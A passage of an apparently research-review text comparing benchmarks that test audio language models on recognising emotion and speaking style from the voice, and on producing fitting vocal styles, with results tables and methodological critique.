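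In the neutral-text condition, actors say emotionally neutral sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in different emotions, so only the voice conveys the emotion. EchoMind, a benchmark that covers both hearing and speaking, uses neutral scripts for the same reason. In the matched condition, words and voice broadly agree. The mismatched condition uses sarcastic lines from television shows, with one emotion label for the words and another for the delivery. The last condition contains only nonverbal sounds such as laughs and sighs. In the three conditions with words, the researchers presented the transcript alone, the recording alone and both together.

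They tested two Gemini models and three open ones, plus a text-only model that answered only the transcript questions. The table gives accuracy from the recording alone. The figure in brackets is what the model would score if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random. For example, if a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and 15% of the clips are neutral, its "neutral" answers would be right on about 12% of all clips even if it ignored the sound.

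| Model | Neutral text (%) | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | No words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 (10.9) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 (11.3) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
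| Guessing evenly | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Always the commonest label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

(The 6.7% is probably too low, since no question has more than ten options.)

The neutral-text column is the clearest test of whether a model can recognise emotion from the voice alone. Four of the five models score at least twice the chance level there, but they are still wrong most of the time, largely because they answer "neutral" too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for 43% of the angry clips and 55% of the sad ones.

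Adding the transcript to these recordings gives a model no new information, since the words are neutral and already audible. But it cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry clips it recognised from 38% to 11%. The written words evidently biased it towards answering "neutral". Not all models have this bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 41.7% with the transcript.

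In the matched condition, the models scored 31% to 39% from the transcript and 31% to 42% from the recording. Using the recording instead of the transcript changed a model's accuracy by between −6 and +5 percentage points, which is very little for a cue that agrees with the words.

The mismatched condition is harder to interpret. Given only the recording, no model beat the 39% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Most models answered "ridicule" or "frustration" for a large share of the clips. Chen, Guo and colleagues think this suggests that models detect the sarcasm but cannot identify the emotion it conveys.

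In one clip the speaker says, "You're right, the party's fantastic. Please, tell me more." The words are labelled as excitement and the voice as anger. The model in the example answered "excitement" with and without a transcript, so it appears to have followed the words. However, when the researchers present the transcript version, they describe the voice as conveying ridicule. "Ridicule" was one of the options, so a model that chose it would have been marked wrong even though its answer matched their description.

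The speaker also says that hearing about the party "never gets old", which many readers would take as sarcasm from the text alone. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) has a similar example, "Well done—now we're both trapped", where the second half shows that the praise isn't sincere. A model tested on sarcasm may therefore answer correctly using only the words, or be marked wrong because the label is debatable.

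### EMIS

Corrêa and colleagues avoided sarcasm by making their own clips. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences. Some name an emotion, like the one about the puppy, some imply one ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night") and some are neutral. Three speech synthesisers produced every sentence in an angry, a happy, a neutral and a sad voice, copying the emotion from about 30 seconds of real speech. The dataset, EMIS, has 1,248 clips, and in three quarters of them the voice and the words differ in emotion.

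The researchers gave these clips to four open models that take speech as input and answer in text. They told the models to use only the tone of voice, ignore the meaning of the words, and reply with one of the four emotions. For comparison, they trained a recogniser based on emotion2vec, which works from the sound alone.

The table shows how often each system's answer matched the voice and how often it matched the words, averaged over the three synthesisers.

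| System | Words name an emotion: voice / words (%) | Words imply an emotion: voice / words (%) | Neutral words: voice / words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27 / 97 | 33 / 77 | 39 / 82 |
| DeSTA2 | 26 / 96 | 28 / 90 | 34 / 9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26 / 98 | 30 / 73 | 25 / 9 |
| SALMONN | 28 / 84 | 28 / 25 | 30 / 84 |
| Sound-only recogniser | 50 / 30 | 49 / 32 | 49 / 6 |

The two figures in a cell can add up to more than 100 because words and voice agree in a quarter of the clips. A system that always followed the words would score 25 / 100, and the four models come close to this when the words name an emotion. Audio Flamingo 3 scored exactly that with one synthesiser. Across all the clips, Corrêa and colleagues found a Cramér's V (0 is no association, 1 is perfect association) of 0.65 between the models' answers and the words, and 0.08 between their answers and the voice.

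The recogniser identified the emotion in the voice about half the time, whatever the words were, so the sound contains usable evidence of emotion. The comparison favours the recogniser somewhat, because it was trained on recordings from the same collection that the synthesisers imitated.

On the 312 clips with neutral sentences, Audio Flamingo 3 answered "neutral" 256 times and named an emotion 56 times. Its answer matched the voice 122 times. Only 78 of the clips have a neutral voice, so it must have been right on at least 44 of the 56 clips where it named an emotion (79%). It can evidently recognise some emotions in a synthetic voice, but it usually answers "neutral" instead, and words that suggest an emotion almost completely override the voice.

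SALMONN failed in a different way. When the words named an emotion, it followed them, but when they only implied one, its answer matched them just 25% of the time. It probably answered "neutral" whenever it found no emotion word, which would mean it failed to understand the sentence as well as the voice.

### Whether people hear the intended emotion

If people can't hear the anger in a synthetic voice, a model's answer of "happy" shouldn't count as an error. Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify the emotions in a sample of their clips. The listeners were right 70.8% of the time for real recordings, compared with 62.0% for speech synthesised by F5-TTS, 58.1% for CosyVoice2 and 39.4% for StyleTTS2.

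Many of the StyleTTS2 clips are therefore poor test items, but unclear voices can't explain the main result. If they could, the models would follow the voice more often when the synthesiser is clearer, and they don't. When the words named an emotion, Qwen2-Audio followed the words 99.3% of the time with StyleTTS2 and 98.7% with the clearer F5-TTS.

In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) had four people judge a sample of 100 EMIS recordings in which words and voice conflict. Their judgements matched the intended emotion 51.7% of the time. They agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On the clips where at least three people agreed, accuracy rose to 69.4%. So perhaps half of the labels are doubtful to human listeners, and no model could be expected to score near 100%.

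The models did far worse than the people. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of the seven, identified the emotion in the voice in 14.6% of the conflicting clips, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4% for GPT-4o Audio. The people chose from given options, while the models answered freely, which explains some of the gap but hardly all of it.

Real speech shows the same result in a less extreme form. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) studied two collections of acted speech and one of unscripted online video. They estimated the emotion in each transcript from a dictionary of word ratings and the emotion in each voice with a separate model, then measured conflict as the distance between the two estimates. This measure agreed fairly well with human judgements of conflict (a rank correlation of 0.65).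 In all three collections, when the models received both audio and text, they were more likely to make errors as conflict increased. Simple classifiers trained on the same two sets of estimates did not show this pattern, which suggests that the words and voice contained the necessary information but the models combined it badly.

Jing and Laban cite experiments in which listeners could not fully ignore either the words or the voice when the two conflicted, but often relied more on the voice. The models that Corrêa, Xiong and their colleagues tested rely more on the words.

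### The effect of the question

Models follow instructions closely, so a question that mentions "words" or "meaning" might push them towards the transcript. This is a concern in LISTEN, which draws each question at random from a set of paraphrases and uses different sets for different inputs. A model given only the transcript might be asked for the emotion in the "literal meaning" of a statement, while one given both transcript and recording might be asked for the speaker's "true emotional state". The second wording suggests that the words may mislead, so when models switch from "happiness" to "ridicule" after receiving the audio, part of the switch may come from the question.

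A worse case occurs in the condition without words. The model was asked which emotional tone the "literal meaning of this statement" conveyed, but the clip contained only laughter, which has no literal meaning. The model answered "happiness" and was marked wrong because the label was "excitement". If many items are like this one, the low scores in that condition understate how well the models recognise emotion from sound.

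Corrêa and colleagues instead told the models to disregard the words, with little success. Xiong and colleagues asked what the emotional tone of the speaker's voice was and got the same pattern on the same recordings. The models' reliance on words in EMIS is therefore not an artefact of one badly phrased question.

Misleading questions make emotion recognition worse. Xiong and colleagues paired clips with false statements such as "The speaker sounds cheerful and upbeat in this recording." GPT-4o Audio repeated the false description 94.8% of the time. When the statement was true, it gave the right answer 93.6% of the time. In both cases, it seems to have taken the emotion from the text of the request.

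### Hearing the voice and not using it

Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that current models largely "transcribe" and do not "listen". This conclusion combines two claims. The first is that models follow the words when words and voice conflict, which the evidence from 2025 supports well. The second is that the information in the voice never reaches the model, which later work mostly contradicts.

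Xiong and colleagues argue that models perceive the voice but don't rely on it, though their evidence that models perceive it is weak. They compared clips in which words and voice agree with clips in which they conflict, and counted how often a judge's verdict on the model's answer changed. GPT-4o Audio scores between 94% and 99% on this measure for emotion, but a model that ignored the voice completely would also appear highly sensitive to sound. It would answer "happy" to both versions of a happy sentence, and the verdict would change because that answer is right when the voice agrees and wrong when it conflicts.

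Better evidence comes from the models' internal states. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used recordings of the same sentences spoken with different emotions, or as a question and as a statement. They checked which answer the model's internal state favoured shortly before it replied, and could read the correct category in eight of eleven combinations of model and task. They then compared the model's answers to the recording with its answers to a transcript alone and to a transcript with a written note on how the speaker sounded. In seven of the eight, the recording helped less than the written note, and in one of those seven it didn't help at all.

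Editing that internal state could also push a model's answers towards an emotion, so the state does influence the reply. However, the edit made the chosen answer more likely in general and did not selectively correct mistakes. Phi-4-multimodal was an exception to the main finding because its audio encoder lost much of the emotional information before the language model could use it.

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much models gain from the sound on existing benchmarks. They gave each question with the original recording (accuracy $O$), with a synthetic voice reading the transcript ($T$), with the written transcript ($A$), and with transcript and recording together ($AO$). The two gains are

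$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

A model that uses only the words gains nothing on either measure. On tasks about a recording as a whole, such as identifying the speaker's emotion or accent, 19 open models averaged 46.7% accuracy, with gains of 9.8 and 8.0 points on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75.3%, with gains of 27.7 and 23.8 points. These tasks cover more than emotion and don't put words and voice in conflict, but Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses much more than a transcript. Extra training on questions about sound raised the open model Qwen2.5-Omni from 56.7% to 69.5%, and Peng and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement came from greater use of the recording.

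Commercial voice systems can also detect emotion in a voice without acting on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026), a synthetic caller told an emergency dispatcher that everything was fine, either calmly or while crying. All five human listeners heard distress in the crying clip. When asked directly, GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus also detected distress far more often in the crying clip than in the calm one. But when these models played the dispatcher, they ended the call in all five runs with the crying caller, as they did with the calm one. Instructing them to consider tone of voice changed the outcome in only one run.

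The same kind of instruction worked much better in a second scenario, where a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live went from approving all five transfers to passing all five on for further checks. It still approved most transfers when the customer was calm, so it wasn't merely being more cautious. Bartelds and colleagues used one pair of clips for each emotion, which is enough to show that these systems can detect some strong emotions, but not to show how reliably.

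Models still seem to miss other vocal cues. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models did no better than chance at detecting pain in the voices of people reading neutral sentences, even after 20 examples. The same models were almost always right when the speakers described their pain in words.

### Free descriptions

Describing a recording freely is harder than answering a multiple-choice question about it, because the model has to identify the features itself, without a question that names the feature and lists the right answer among the options. StyleInstructCaps, the test set of *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, asks for free descriptions. Three text models compare each description with the recording's metadata (the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, pace and emotion, plus background noise) and rate how well it fits and how much of it is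 unsupported. A separate rating covers whether the description follows the instruction, for example by describing only the emotion.

| Source of description | Fit with metadata (1–10) | Unsupported content (0–10, lower is better) | Following the instruction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 6.32 | 5.50 | 8.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.75 | 3.86 | 7.99 |
| GPT-Audio | 5.70 | 5.14 | – |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.88 | 6.43 | 8.21 |
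| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | 3.62 | 1.26 | 6.11 |
| Benchmark's reference captions | 9.86 | 0.22 | 8.48 |

Among the nine open models without special training, MOSS-Audio writes the descriptions that best fit the metadata, but they still fit far less well than the reference captions. Audio Flamingo 3 writes the kind of description the user wants, so a developer who checked only the form of its output would rate it highly, but the judges rated 64% of its captions as seriously hallucinated. MERaLiON-AudioLLM invents little, but its descriptions also fit the metadata poorly.

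Training on style descriptions raised SALMONN's fit score on this test from 4.68 to 7.35. On recordings from a different source, the trained version scored 6.30 and the untrained version 6.28. The training may have taught SALMONN how this dataset describes voices more than it improved the model's ability to recognise vocal style.

The judges never hear the recordings. To check the judges' choices, the researchers had 13 people listen to the audio and choose the better of two captions, and the majority agreed with the judges on 86% of pairs. A bigger problem here is that the benchmark doesn't separate words from voice. In one sample record, the speaker's emotion is "awed", and she says she can't believe how talented someone is. A model could describe her as awed from the transcript alone, so the scores may overstate how much models learn about emotion from the sound.

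### Recognition without production

None of these tests shows whether a model could produce an emotion it fails to recognise. The four models in EMIS answer only in text. Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 can speak, but in LISTEN they only choose a label. Bartelds and colleagues tested systems that reply aloud, but they scored the systems' decisions and not the voice used to announce them.

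LISTEN and the StyleBench test of control have two models in common, Qwen2.5-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Qwen2.5-Omni did better both at recognising emotion in neutral sentences and at changing the emotion in its own speech on request. With only two models, though, the rankings on two unrelated tests would agree half the time by chance.

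## The same models scored on hearing and on speaking

A better comparison would test many models on both abilities using the same recordings, and *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to do this. One of its scripts is "I got my test results back today", which could be good or bad news. If the speaker sounds happy, a fitting reply is excited and asks how she did; if she sounds sad, it is gentle and offers to listen. The same recording can therefore test whether a model recognises her emotion and whether it answers in a suitable voice.

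### How EchoMind works

GPT-4o wrote the 1,137 scripts, and three of the researchers had to approve each one. Speech synthesisers then read most scripts in three styles (intended, contrasting and neutral), which gave 3,356 recordings. The researchers made and checked the expressive clips one at a time, sometimes rejecting dozens of attempts.

The benchmark covers 39 vocal attributes. Twenty-three concern the speaker or the voice, including six emotions, shouting, whispering, fast and slow speech, hoarseness, sighs, and the speaker's age and gender. The other 16 are background sounds, such as rain or a barking dog. A model's "voice understanding" score therefore covers much besides style.

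EchoMind has three levels. At the understanding level, the model transcribes the recordings and answers multiple-choice questions about what it hears, such as the speaker's most likely emotion. At the reasoning level, it answers questions that require combining the words with the voice. In one type, it picks the most empathetic of four written replies to the speaker. At the conversation level, the model replies to the speaker aloud.

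These levels roughly match the three steps of style adaptation. Choosing a fitting reply is hard even when the model doesn't have to speak it. Models averaged 38% accuracy at choosing the most empathetic reply, the lowest average of the ten reasoning tasks. Guessing would give 25%, and the best model, GPT-4o-Audio, got 59%.

Some scripts are less neutral than the design requires. "I've done everything that's been asked of me, and still nothing changes" suggests frustration in any voice, and even the sample reply to the neutral reading offers sympathy. Another script praises the user's hairdresser or stylist for doing "something incredible", and the options for the speaker's emotion are surprise, fear, disgust and happiness, so a model could rule out fear and disgust from the transcript. EchoMind therefore reduces the influence of the words on the understanding scores but doesn't remove it.

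### The Vocal Empathy Score

Zhou and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the voice of each spoken reply with a Vocal Empathy Score (VES) from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reply's intensity, pitch, rhythm and tone closely match the speaker's state and convey suitable care. A 3 means that the emotion goes in the right direction but is too weak, a 2 means that most of the style is wrong for the speaker, and a 1 means that the voice is flat and mechanical.

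Nobody asks the model for a particular style in this test, so the VES measures style adaptation rather than obedience. A model that can whisper, shout or sound delighted on command could still score low by choosing the wrong tone. As with VStyle's empathy requests, a model with a single warm voice could get a decent score with little control over its style.

The scoring rule is also ambiguous about what counts as a suitable voice. It rewards a voice that matches the speaker's state, but EchoMind's sample reply to an angry speaker is calm and compassionate. A judge who applied the rule literally would mark that reply down for not sounding angry.

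The reported scores do not all come from the same prompt either. The researchers tried three prompts with each model and reported the best result. Six of the ten models that can speak, including GPT-4o-Audio, did best when the prompt told them to consider the speaker's voice as well as the words. GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and VITA-Audio did best with no prompt, and EchoX did best with a basic prompt that did not mention the voice.

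### Ten models on both tests

The table compares voice understanding with the VES. The emotion column covers only the questions about the speaker's emotion. The last column is the difference between a model's rank on voice understanding and its rank on the VES.

| Model | Voice understanding (%) | Emotion questions (%) | VES (1–5) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 66.25 | 67.81 | 3.34 | 0 |
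| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.87 | 56.87 | 3.24 | 1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 49.27 | 39.61 | 3.29 | 1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 43.58 | 53.60 | 2.40 | 3 |
| Step-Audio | 40.74 | 51.89 | 3.20 | 1 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 36.24 | 43.32 | 2.06 | 3 |
| EchoX | 35.90 | 22.42 | 1.40 | 3 |
| OpenS2S | 31.18 | 28.97 | 2.98 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 25.54 | 25.35 | 2.95 | 3 |
| VITA-Audio | 25.24 | 21.91 | 2.13 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. With $d_i$ as the difference in rank for model $i$ and $n$ as the number of models, it is

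$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 52}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.68$$

Models that understand voices better therefore tend to reply in a more suitable voice. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.9. Using only the emotion questions gives a similar correlation of 0.62.

Even a reliable correlation of this size would provide little evidence about style control. The VES partly depends on understanding, so the two scores should rise together even if recognising sadness and sounding sad on request are unrelated abilities.

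The correlation also doesn't show how little the VES distinguishes the best models. GPT-4o-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio are within 0.14 points of each other on the VES, although their understanding scores range from 41% to 66%.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. EchoX scores 35.90% for voice understanding in the main results, but about 26% for both men and women in the breakdown by speaker gender. Using 26% raises the correlation to 0.75. Kimi-Audio has a VES of 3.29 in the main results but 2.79 for male speakers and 2.98 for female speakers, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts. Also lowering Kimi-Audio's score to about 2.9 reduces the correlation to 0.61.

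### Models that score no better than guessing

GLM-4-Voice is second to last on voice understanding, but its VES is only 0.39 below the best. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may have trouble with multiple-choice questions rather than with hearing. They think VITA-Audio may have the same problem.

Most of the questions have four options, and a few types seem to have two or three. A model that guessed would get about 26% overall, with each type weighted by its number of questions. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio score about 25%, and so does EchoX if the lower figure is right. GLM-4-Voice is within six percentage points of the score expected from guessing on each of the eight question types.

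The results for fast and slow speech support the researchers' explanation. GLM-4-Voice tells the two apart 52% of the time, close to chance, even though slow speech reaches it as more tokens than fast speech. It therefore has information about pace, which suggests that its difficulty is with the question. Its conversational replies also got worse when the researchers added a prompt, another sign that it handles instructions poorly.

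However, a VES of 2.95 corresponds to a weak expression of roughly the right feeling, which a friendly default voice might achieve, so it doesn't prove that GLM-4-Voice detects emotion in a speaker's voice. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's voice changes when the same script is spoken in a different style. They could also replace the multiple-choice question with an open one.

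Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and LLaMA-Omni2 show the opposite pattern. They answer 54% and 43% of the emotion questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but have VES scores of only 2.40 and 2.06. They probably have trouble producing emotion, since they were also the two models that hardly changed the emotion in their speech on request in StyleBench.

EchoMind and StyleBench tested five of the same models, so their results can be compared to see which EchoMind score is more closely related to style control. Success at the first requested change of emotion in StyleBench has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the VES and −0.5 with accuracy on EchoMind's emotion questions. Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice lead on control but are the two worst of the five at naming emotions. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and GLM-4-Voice's score may understate its ability to recognize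 emotions because it had trouble with the question format. Without GLM-4-Voice, the correlation between control and recognition is −0.2. Still, these results give no sign that the models best at naming emotions are also best at producing them.

### People disagree with the judge

Zhou and colleagues had three people rate each reply from three of the models, using a sample of six cases for each vocal attribute. The raters also listened to a model's replies to the same script spoken in different styles and rated how well the replies changed to suit each style.

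| Model | VES from Gemini | VES from people | Change between styles (people, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio | 3.35 | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.27 | 3.73 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.34 | 2.49 | 3.50 |

Gemini rated the three models almost equally. Human raters put GPT-4o-Audio far below the other two, and their ranking was the exact reverse of the ranking on voice understanding. They mostly objected to GPT-4o-Audio's long, formal replies and formal voice, and preferred the other two models' softer, warmer voices.

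Much of the apparent link depends on one disputed rating. Replacing Gemini's rating of GPT-4o-Audio (3.34) with the human rating (2.49) would lower the correlation across the ten models from 0.68 to 0.42. This mixes two rating scales, but it probably favors GPT-4o-Audio, because people gave the other two models higher scores than Gemini did.

In the last column, GPT-4o-Audio's replies varied most appropriately with the speaker's style, even though people found its voice the least empathetic. The model seems to detect differences between speakers and respond to them, but listeners still find its manner cold, so improving its hearing wouldn't make it sound warmer.

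The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between raters on vocal empathy ranged from 0.38 to 0.53, depending on the model, and was lowest for GPT-4o-Audio. Gemini's agreement with the raters ranged from 0.34 to 0.45. There may still be a reason to prefer the human ratings, because *EmoS* (2026), which tests models as judges of emotional speech, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often overrates replies that make sense but have the wrong tone. GPT-4o-Audio wrote the most relevant replies in EchoMind, so it would benefit from such a bias.

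A second automatic measure in EchoMind raises the same doubt. For each recording, GPT-4o predicts which emotion a good reply should express, and emotion2vec then identifies the emotion in the model's actual reply. The resulting score, EmoAlign, is meant to capture much the same thing as the VES, but the rank correlation between the two across the ten models is −0.04. Kimi-Audio is second on the VES and last on EmoAlign, while LLaMA-Omni2 is second to last on the VES and second on EmoAlign. If EmoAlign replaces the VES, the correlation with voice understanding falls from 0.68 to 0.18.

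So the size of the link between hearing and speaking depends heavily on who or what judges the speech, while understanding is scored against a correct answer for each question.

Synthetic input may also make EchoMind easier than real conversation. Two people with voice-acting experience recorded 491 of the scripts, and the three best models did worse on these recordings at all three levels. The VES fell most for sighs, coughs and similar sounds (by 0.39), then for volume (0.29) and pace (0.18). It rose slightly for emotion (by 0.04), so the models' handling of emotional speech doesn't seem to depend on synthetic voices.

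### Telling the model what it should have heard

If poor hearing holds the models back, they should reply better when told what is in the voice. Zhou and colleagues gave three models the recording together with the correct vocal cue, such as that the speaker sounds sad. The table includes a second score, from 1 to 5, for how well the words of the reply take account of the speaker's voice.

| Model | Words reflect the voice: before / after | VES: before / after |
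|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.42 / 4.45 | 3.34 / 4.42 |
| Step-Audio | 3.09 / 4.19 | 3.20 / 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.92 / 3.68 | 3.24 / 3.75 |

Every score rises, though the models are unchanged. They can all speak more fittingly than they normally do, so perception is a bottleneck. The prompt used for the "before" scores already included an instruction to consider the speaker's voice, so a reminder to pay attention doesn't fully explain the improvement.

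But perception doesn't fully explain the gains from the cue. If the cue only supplied what a model failed to hear, the model with the worst hearing should gain the most. GPT-4o-Audio answered the most questions about the voice correctly, yet it also had the largest gain, with its VES rising by 1.08. Step-Audio answered the fewest of the three correctly and gained 0.84. Qwen2.5-Omni was close behind GPT-4o-Audio on hearing but gained only 0.51.

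A model may also find a cue easier to use when it is named than when it is heard, as was usually the case in Peng and Nuchged's experiments. GPT-4o-Audio may have recognised many of the cues in EchoMind but made little use of them until they were labelled.

Differences in style control probably explain why the models gain different amounts from the cue. A cue that the speaker is sad helps only if the model can produce a gentle voice. The three models scored within 0.14 points of each other on the VES without the cue, and up to 0.67 points apart with it. Without the cue, poor use of the speaker's voice may have hidden differences in how well the models could speak.

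GPT-4o-Audio falls 0.58 short of a perfect score, and Qwen2.5-Omni falls 1.25 short. Some of the gap must come from choosing the wrong tone or failing to produce the right one, and some may come from the judge, Gemini, which might not give a 5 even to an excellent human reply. None of it can come from failing to detect the cue. GPT-4o-Audio's 4.42 is Gemini's rating, so it doesn't show that the people who disliked the model's formal voice would like it any better.

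### URO-Bench and its two kinds of emotion task

EchoMind has no tasks that require a model to speak in a named style, so it cannot directly compare style understanding with style control. *URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to allow that comparison. It has 40 test sets, half in a basic track and half in a harder "pro" track. In its tests, open models answered everyday questions fairly well but did poorly with paralinguistic information.

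*From Text to Talk* (2025) lists three relevant English tasks. UnderEmotion has 137 items on understanding the speaker's mood. GenEmotion has 54 items that require a reply in a specified tone, and GenStyle has 44 that require a specified style.

UnderEmotion is harder to classify. *OpenS2S* (2025), the report on one of the models in EchoMind, uses it to measure adaptation, meaning whether a model perceives the user's emotional state and responds appropriately. *MULTI-Bench* (2025) reuses the task but lists it under emotion recognition, and has a language model grade the responses. A sympathetic answer is good evidence of recognition only if the recorded words are neutral.

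The scoring differs as well. *CoSTA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows URO-Bench in transcribing spoken replies and having a text model rate the transcripts. A transcript omits tone of voice, so a kind sentence spoken in a bored voice can still score well. This method suits a test of understanding better than a test of control.

Scores for URO-Bench's broad categories mix style with other skills. *UltraVoice* (2025), for example, reports averages for "understanding", which includes questions about music as well as mood, and "oral conversation", which includes ordinary chat, singing and replies in several languages as well as requests for a particular tone. Overall averages have the same problem. *VISAGENT* (2026) reports an average of 66.5 for its model on seven of the harder Chinese test sets, more than six points ahead of the best of three rivals, but better reasoning could produce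 that lead without any improvement in style.

The production tasks also have few items. If each reply were scored as right or wrong, a score of 50% on GenEmotion's 54 items would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

### WavBench

*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition and production separately on the same ten attributes. In the explicit understanding task, the user might ask, "Can you perceive my emotions?", and the model must identify the emotion. In the explicit generation task, the user might ask for a reply in a cheerful tone. Gemini 3 Pro then labels the style of the reply, which counts as correct if the label matches the request.

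The table gives the percentage recognised, then the percentage produced, for each of the five style attributes. The last column averages all ten attributes, which also include age, gender, language, music and background sounds.

| Model | Emotion | Speed | Volume | Pitch | Accent | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 86 / 96 | 48 / 67 | 42 / 82 | 24 / 86 | 16 / 74 | 48.7 / 79.2 |
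| Qwen3-Omni | 93 / 90 | 47 / 44 | 34 / 56 | 32 / 77 | 38 / 38 | 49.6 / 62.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 75 / 67 | 44 / 69 | 51 / 57 | 34 / 56 | 21 / 22 | 57.4 / 55.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 77 / 57 | 49 / 52 | 31 / 60 | 24 / 80 | 27 / 23 | 41.0 / 46.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 77 / 50 | 55 / 47 | 38 / 64 | 23 / 47 | 11 / 4 | 52.8 / 41.1 |

The models rank differently on recognition than on production when scores are averaged over all ten attributes. GPT-4o Audio is fourth at recognition and first at production, while Kimi-Audio is second at recognition and last at production. The rank correlation is −0.2.

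Averaging only the five style attributes moves Qwen3-Omni up to first place on recognition and Kimi-Audio down to last, because Kimi-Audio's high average came largely from identifying languages, music and background sounds. The rank correlation changes from −0.2 to 0.5, so its sign depends on which attributes count as style. With five models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

Comparing individual models is more informative here than the correlations. GPT-4o Audio recognises accents less often than Qwen3-Omni (16% against 38%) but produces them about twice as often (74% against 38%). The ranking of Step-Audio 2 mini and GPT-4o Audio also reverses between the two tests on pitch and volume. A difference in difficulty between the tests would not reverse a ranking, so if the scoring is fair to both models in each pair, they are good at different things.

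GPT-4o Audio may sometimes decline to guess a person's accent or age. A refusal would count as a recognition error, so the model's score may understate how well it recognizes these traits. This explanation is less plausible for pitch, because describing someone's pitch is unlikely to offend them.

For pitch, however, none of the five models does meaningfully better than chance at recognition. They score between 23% and 34%, and guessing among the three labels (low, normal and high) would get about 33%. Production is far better, at 47% to 86%, which makes pitch the clearest case in WavBench of models producing a style that they cannot name when they hear it. Some of the gap may arise because a model can raise its pitch relative to its own usual voice, but has to judge a stranger's pitch without knowing how that person normally sounds.

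Emotion is the only style attribute on which every model scores well above chance in both hearing and speaking. The models' emotion rankings on the two tasks agree moderately, with a correlation of 0.56, and GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni take the top two places on both.

The recognition scores for emotion are surprisingly high. Qwen3-Omni gets 93% here but got 29% in LISTEN when the sentences were neutral. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues used emotion2vec to remove recordings whose intended emotion wasn't clear enough, so the test contains easy examples. They also banned verbal clues to the style from their implicit dialogues but describe no such ban for the explicit questions, so some of the models may be inferring the emotion from the words.

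The production scores could have a similar flaw. Gemini 3 Pro receives the words of the reply along with the voice, so it might rate a flat voice as cheerful because the words are "That's fantastic news!" Xiong and colleagues found that the related Gemini 3 Flash almost always missed the emotion in a voice when the words suggested a different one. If both tests partly reward good use of words, a strong language model will do well on both, and that alone could explain the agreement on emotion.

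### Fitting replies without a request

WavBench also has implicit dialogues, in which the user's voice conveys something that nobody mentions. Gemini 3 Pro scores the content and the vocal style of each reply separately, from 0 to 10. The table shows the style scores for single exchanges and four-turn dialogues, beside the averages for the explicit tasks.

| Model | Explicit recognition (%) | Explicit production (%) | Implicit style, one turn | Implicit style, four turns |
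|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 57.4 | 55.7 | 3.50 | 1.21 |
| Kimi-Audio | 52.8 | 41.1 | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.6 | 62.0 | 3.17 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 48.7 | 79.2 | 2.96 | 1.23 |
| MiMo-Audio | 41.0 | 46.9 | 2.47 | 1.04 |

There is weak evidence that hearing limits adaptation more than control does. For one turn, the five models rank in the same order on implicit style as on recognition, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But this is one perfect match among several comparisons, each with only five models. The four-turn scores correlate more strongly with production (0.8) than with recognition (0.2), though they differ by only 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, so their order may not mean much.

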